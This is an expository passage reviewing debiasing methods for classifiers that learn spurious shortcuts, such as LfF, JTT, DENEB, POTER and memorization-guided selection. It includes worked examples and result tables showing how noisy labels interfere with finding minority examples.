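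Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and colleagues published in 2020, trains two networks at the same time. As *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) describes it, one network concentrates on the easy correlations and the other on the examples that the first one gets wrong. The weight of an example is

W = L_b/(L_b + L_d)

where L_b is the loss of the biased network and L_d that of the second network. Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.5 on two examples, and the biased network has a loss of 0.1 on one and 2.3 on the other. The first example gets a weight of 0.17 and the second 0.82.

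None of the three methods requires labels showing which training examples belong to the minority. But researchers usually use a validation set with group labels to decide when to stop training the first network or how strongly to weight its errors.

### A dataset with both problems

Suppose a two-class training set has 1,000 examples. In 900 of them, the core feature and the shortcut both agree with the label. Another 50 are correctly labelled minority examples, and the last 50 are majority examples with flipped labels. The core feature therefore agrees with the label in 950 examples and the shortcut in 900.

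A network that has learned only the shortcut, at its best confidence of 2.2, has a loss of 0.11 on the first 900 examples and 2.3 on the other 100. The minority examples and the flipped ones have the same loss, so loss cannot be used to tell them apart. The table shows each feature's reliability under several treatments, counting repeated examples each time they appear.

| Treatment of the 100 high-loss examples | Wrong labels in the training set | Core feature ρ_c | Shortcut ρ_s |
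|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Drop all 100 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeat each 9 times | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Repeat each 20 times | 34% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Drop the flipped ones, repeat the others 18 times | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Dropping all 100 tied examples removes every wrong label, but it also removes all the evidence that the shortcut can fail. Small-loss selection with the correct noise rate of 5% would drop only 50 of them, and on average half of those would be minority examples.

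Repeating the examples nine times makes the shortcut useless, as intended, but a quarter of the labels are now wrong. With more than 18 repetitions, the best single rule is to predict the opposite of the shortcut. At 20 repetitions this rule is right 69% of the time, compared with 66% for the core feature.

Flipped minority labels agree with the shortcut and so have a low loss from the start. Neither kind of method would find them.

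### What can tell the two groups apart

The tie breaks if the network has learned a little of the core feature. Suppose its output is z_c + 2z_s, where z_c and z_s are the predictions of the core feature and the shortcut. When they disagree, the network still predicts the shortcut's class, but less confidently. The table gives its loss and the *entropy* of its prediction, a measure of uncertainty that ranges from 0 bits when one class has all the probability to 1 bit when both classes have equal probability.

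| Example | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct label | 0.05 | 0.28 bits |
| Majority, flipped label | 3.05 | 0.28 bits |
| Minority, correct label | 1.31 | 0.84 bits |
| Minority, flipped label | 0.31 | 0.84 bits |

Entropy is computed without the label, so it separates majority from minority examples whatever their labels. In this idealised case the loss also separates the groups, but real examples vary in difficulty, so the losses of the two high-loss groups can overlap.

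Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, found this pattern in trained networks. The scores that LfF and JTT use mixed correctly labelled minority examples with mislabelled majority ones, whereas entropy grouped the examples by whether they fitted the shortcut. Their method, DENEB, has three steps:

1. Train a network mainly on examples that are probably correctly labelled majority ones, chosen at each epoch by their low loss.
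2. Compute the entropy of its prediction for every training example, and sample examples in proportion to it.
3. Train the final network on these samples with an existing label-noise method.

The order of the last two steps matters. When Ahn and Yun ran label-noise methods first, the methods removed nearly all of about 5,000 wrong labels but also discarded many minority examples. Giving the minority examples 50 times their normal weight protected them, because the network then learned them and their loss fell. That test required knowing which examples were in the minority, and DENEB uses entropy in place of that knowledge.

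### Debiasing methods on noisy labels

Ahn and Yun compared these methods on four image datasets. Two are the coloured digits and a version of CIFAR-10 where each class has its own kind of image corruption, and in both only 1% of examples were exceptions to the shortcut. The other two are photographs of actions, with the place as the shortcut, and portraits labelled by gender, with age as the shortcut. They replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, which made about 9% wrong when there were ten classes. The table gives accuracy on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

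| Method | Coloured digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Actions | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2% | 25.4% | 54.4% | 71.4% |
| LfF | 29.9% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 54.4% |
| JTT | 63.2% | 23.8% | 55.7% | 70.2% |
| Co-teaching | 41.9% | 25.1% | 55.0% | 69.3% |
| DENEB | 91.8% | 26.1% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

LfF did worse than ordinary training on every dataset, though on two the difference was within the variation between runs. DENEB's advantage was very large on coloured digits and negligible on corrupted CIFAR-10. DENEB needed no group labels, and the researchers tuned it on held-out data with the same noise and shortcut as the training set.

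JTT improved accuracy on coloured digits by 24 points, although wrong labels outnumbered the exceptions by about nine to one. The number of classes may explain this. If JTT repeats every high-loss example 20 times, the core feature matches about 38% of the resulting labels and the shortcut matches 31%. The wrong labels are spread over many classes, so they don't support any competing rule. With two classes, as in the 1,000-example case, the wrong labels all support the opposite of the shortcut.

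*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports a similar difference between the two methods. On coloured digits with only 1% random labels, JTT reached 99.3% accuracy and LfF 63.9%. LfF's training collapsed after a few iterations and never recovered.

LfF may be especially sensitive to mislabelled examples because its weights change as the second network trains. If both networks have a loss of 2.3 on a mislabelled example, the example's weight is 0.5. If the second network starts to memorise the wrong label and its loss falls to 0.1, the weight rises to 0.96, which encourages further memorisation. JTT fixes its weights before the second network starts training, so this feedback cannot occur.

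### A clean reference set

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) weights training images by comparing them with trusted examples instead of using their loss. Its method, POTER, draws a reference set of mostly minority examples from a small validation set with correct labels and group labels. A pretrained network converts every image into features. Within each class, POTER calculates the minimum transport cost of moving the training images' features onto those of the reference images. Each training image gets a score f, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. Its training weight is proportional to e^(−f/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are.

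For example, if a landbird in a forest is mislabeled "waterbird", the method compares its features with those of genuine waterbirds on land and gives it a low weight because the features are still far apart. Ordinary waterbirds on water also get low weights. On the standard Waterbirds data, the two minority groups had average weights of 6.3 and 10.2, and the two majority groups had average weights of 0.3 and 1.9.

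Jo and colleagues tested the method on data with randomly flipped labels. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. AFR gives high-loss examples more weight while retraining the last layer. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

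| Flipped labels η | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

On CelebA with 30% of labels flipped, the four methods scored 54.8%, 58.8%, 70.2% and 78.2% in the same order.

Group DRO did badly even though it uses group labels for the whole training set. A group is a combination of a label and a background, so a wrong label can also put an image in the wrong group. If 10% of Waterbirds labels flip and the groups follow the new labels, the waterbirds-on-land group, originally the smallest, will contain about 350 mislabelled landbirds and about 50 genuine waterbirds. Giving that group more weight then mostly amplifies the labelling errors.

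Jo and colleagues tested neighbour-based correction on Waterbirds by flipping only minority labels. As the share of flipped minority labels rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Once most minority labels are wrong, an image's neighbours may have the same wrong label. POTER still scored 78.3%, which is possible because its reference images have correct labels even when most similar training images do not.

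The comparison does not include ordinary training under the same flips, so we cannot tell which methods still help at each noise rate. It also omits last-layer retraining on the same clean validation set, which would be a simpler way to use the information POTER requires.

### When the phases overlap

Even with perfect labels, these methods work only if the network goes through a period in which high loss identifies minority examples. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for this in the neural tangent kernel approximation. If β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and

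β_s(2ρ_s − 1) > β_c

then early in training the expected output has the correct sign on every majority example, with a loss below 0.69, and the wrong sign on every minority example, with a loss above 0.69. When ρ_s = 0.9, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. When ρ_s = 0.6, it has to be more than five times as strong.

Qiu and colleagues measured how well JTT and SPARE found minority examples in practice. If A is the set of examples that a method selects and B is the true minority group, the *Jaccard score* is

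|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. JTT and SPARE identified the minority well when the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature, as with parities of very different lengths. On the harder staircases and the images of cats, dogs and vehicles from the earlier experiments, the score never exceeded 0.5, no matter which epoch the first network was taken from.

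A small number of errors on majority examples can produce such a score. Suppose a training set has 900 majority and 100 minority examples, and the first network misclassifies 90 majority examples and 70 minority examples. JTT selects these 160 examples, so the Jaccard score is 70/190, or 0.37. More than half of the extra weight goes to majority examples, which support the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues then trained a second network using the best selection from any epoch. Its worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the images, which was no better than ordinary training. They also compared four debiasing methods by their final accuracy on balanced data. All four did worse than ordinary training, scoring 35% to 64% on the staircases (against 78%) and 39% to 58% on the images (against 69%).

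Ranking examples by loss was somewhat more promising, because minority examples tended to rank high. But a user would still need to know how many examples to select. Qiu and colleagues used the true size of the minority group, which is usually unknown. They argue that popular benchmarks make debiasing look easier than it is, because the shortcuts in these benchmarks are much simpler than the core features.

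### Shortcuts that do no harm

A shortcut that is harder to learn than the core feature may not need correcting. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measured difficulty by *prediction depth*, a concept from Baldock and colleagues (2021). At each layer of a trained network, they classified an image by the labels of the training images with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this classification no longer changes. An image that the network can classify by a simple feature has a low prediction depth.

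Murali and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Dominoes images in which both features had a reliability of 1. They measured the average depth of each feature separately, then tested the network with the shortcut blanked out.

| Core feature (depth) | Shortcut (depth) | Accuracy from the core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
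| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

The network learned the core feature well whenever the shortcut was harder to learn than the core feature. This is gradient starvation in reverse, because an easy core feature with a reliability of 1 leaves almost no error from which to learn the shortcut. If the core feature were sometimes wrong, some error would remain, and the network might learn even a hard shortcut. Blanking out the shortcut is a more lenient test than scrambling it. The result in the last row is less certain because it varied by about 20 points between runs.

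How hard a shortcut is to learn also depends on the network. In one example, a white patch appears on the left of even digits and on the right of odd ones. This shortcut harms a fully connected network, which can use the patch's position, but not a network that processes pieces of the image without regard to their position.

Murali and colleagues propose monitoring prediction depth during training. A cluster of examples with very low depth suggests that the network is relying on an easy feature, and in their experiments such clusters appeared within two epochs. The check works without group labels, but it does not distinguish an easy shortcut from an easy core feature, so someone still has to look at what the early layers respond to and judge whether it belongs to the task.

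### Debiasing results of 2026

Fazla and Hashemi also proposed a method that uses no group labels, even for validation. It separates the difficulty of the shortcut from that of the core feature by training two networks in turn:

1. Train a biased network. After each epoch, give example i the weight exp(−ℓ_i/m), where ℓ_i is its loss and m the median loss, so that the easiest examples count most.
2. Freeze this network and train a second one. Before computing the loss, add the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to the second network's outputs. The second network then gains little from learning the shortcut again.
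3. Average each example's loss over training, separately for the two networks. The first average measures how poorly the shortcut explains the example, and the second how difficult its core feature is.
4. Select the examples that the shortcut explains poorly, and fill any remaining places with easier examples that cover a range of core difficulty.
5. Train an ordinary network on the selected examples.

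The average loss over training is a low-compute substitute for measuring how much the network memorises each example. The researchers selected only 10% of the training data in their main experiments. The table shows worst-group accuracy and whether each method used group labels.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
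| Ordinary training, balanced classes | No | No | 81.2% | 56.6% |
| LfF | No | Yes | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| JTT | No | Yes | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | Yes | 92.1% | 74.2% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 91.4% | 58.7% |
| Fazla and Hashemi | No | No | 91.9% | 83.4% |

The figures for LfF, JTT, last-layer retraining and Group DRO come from earlier publications, so differences in training may affect the comparison. This could be why LfF appears to do worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi trained all the networks themselves on two other image datasets. Their method improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training from 66.0% to 84.3% on UrbanCars-B and from 73.2% to 79.4% on MetaShift. The best results from other debiasing methods were 78.7% and 76.2%. Two other ways of selecting 10% of the data came closer, one reaching 84.0% on UrbanCars-B with group labels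 and the other 78.0% on MetaShift without them. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

Wrong labels could be especially damaging here. In the dataset with 50 minority examples and 50 flipped labels, a 10% selection contains 100 examples. If the first network had learned only the shortcut, those 100 would be the minority examples and the examples with flipped labels. The core feature would then predict half of the selected labels correctly and the shortcut none, so the final network would learn the shortcut in reverse. The main experiments add no label noise, so they do not test this.

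Yunis studied the network's weights instead of individual examples. In networks for images, speech and text, he found that the largest singular values of the weight matrices grew disproportionately during training. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last barely changed performance. If a shortcut occupies the directions with the largest singular values, steering later training away from them could make the network learn something else.

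This may explain why networks trained with his projected gradient descent over several rounds encoded more information about the photographs, which ordinary networks ignored in favour of digits. The thesis claims success against spurious correlations in simple settings, without special assumptions about the task, loss or architecture. The method does not select high-loss examples, so wrong labels need not harm it as they can harm methods that do. But a network can encode information in its middle layers without using it to classify, and training a classifier that uses it may still require labelled examples on which the shortcut fails.

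Yunis also tried to make the members of an ensemble represent the similarities between examples differently. For images, a linear classifier using this ensemble's features did clearly better on unfamiliar data than one using the features of an ordinary ensemble, whose members differ only in their random starting weights. In language modelling, no version of the approach beat ordinary ensembles.
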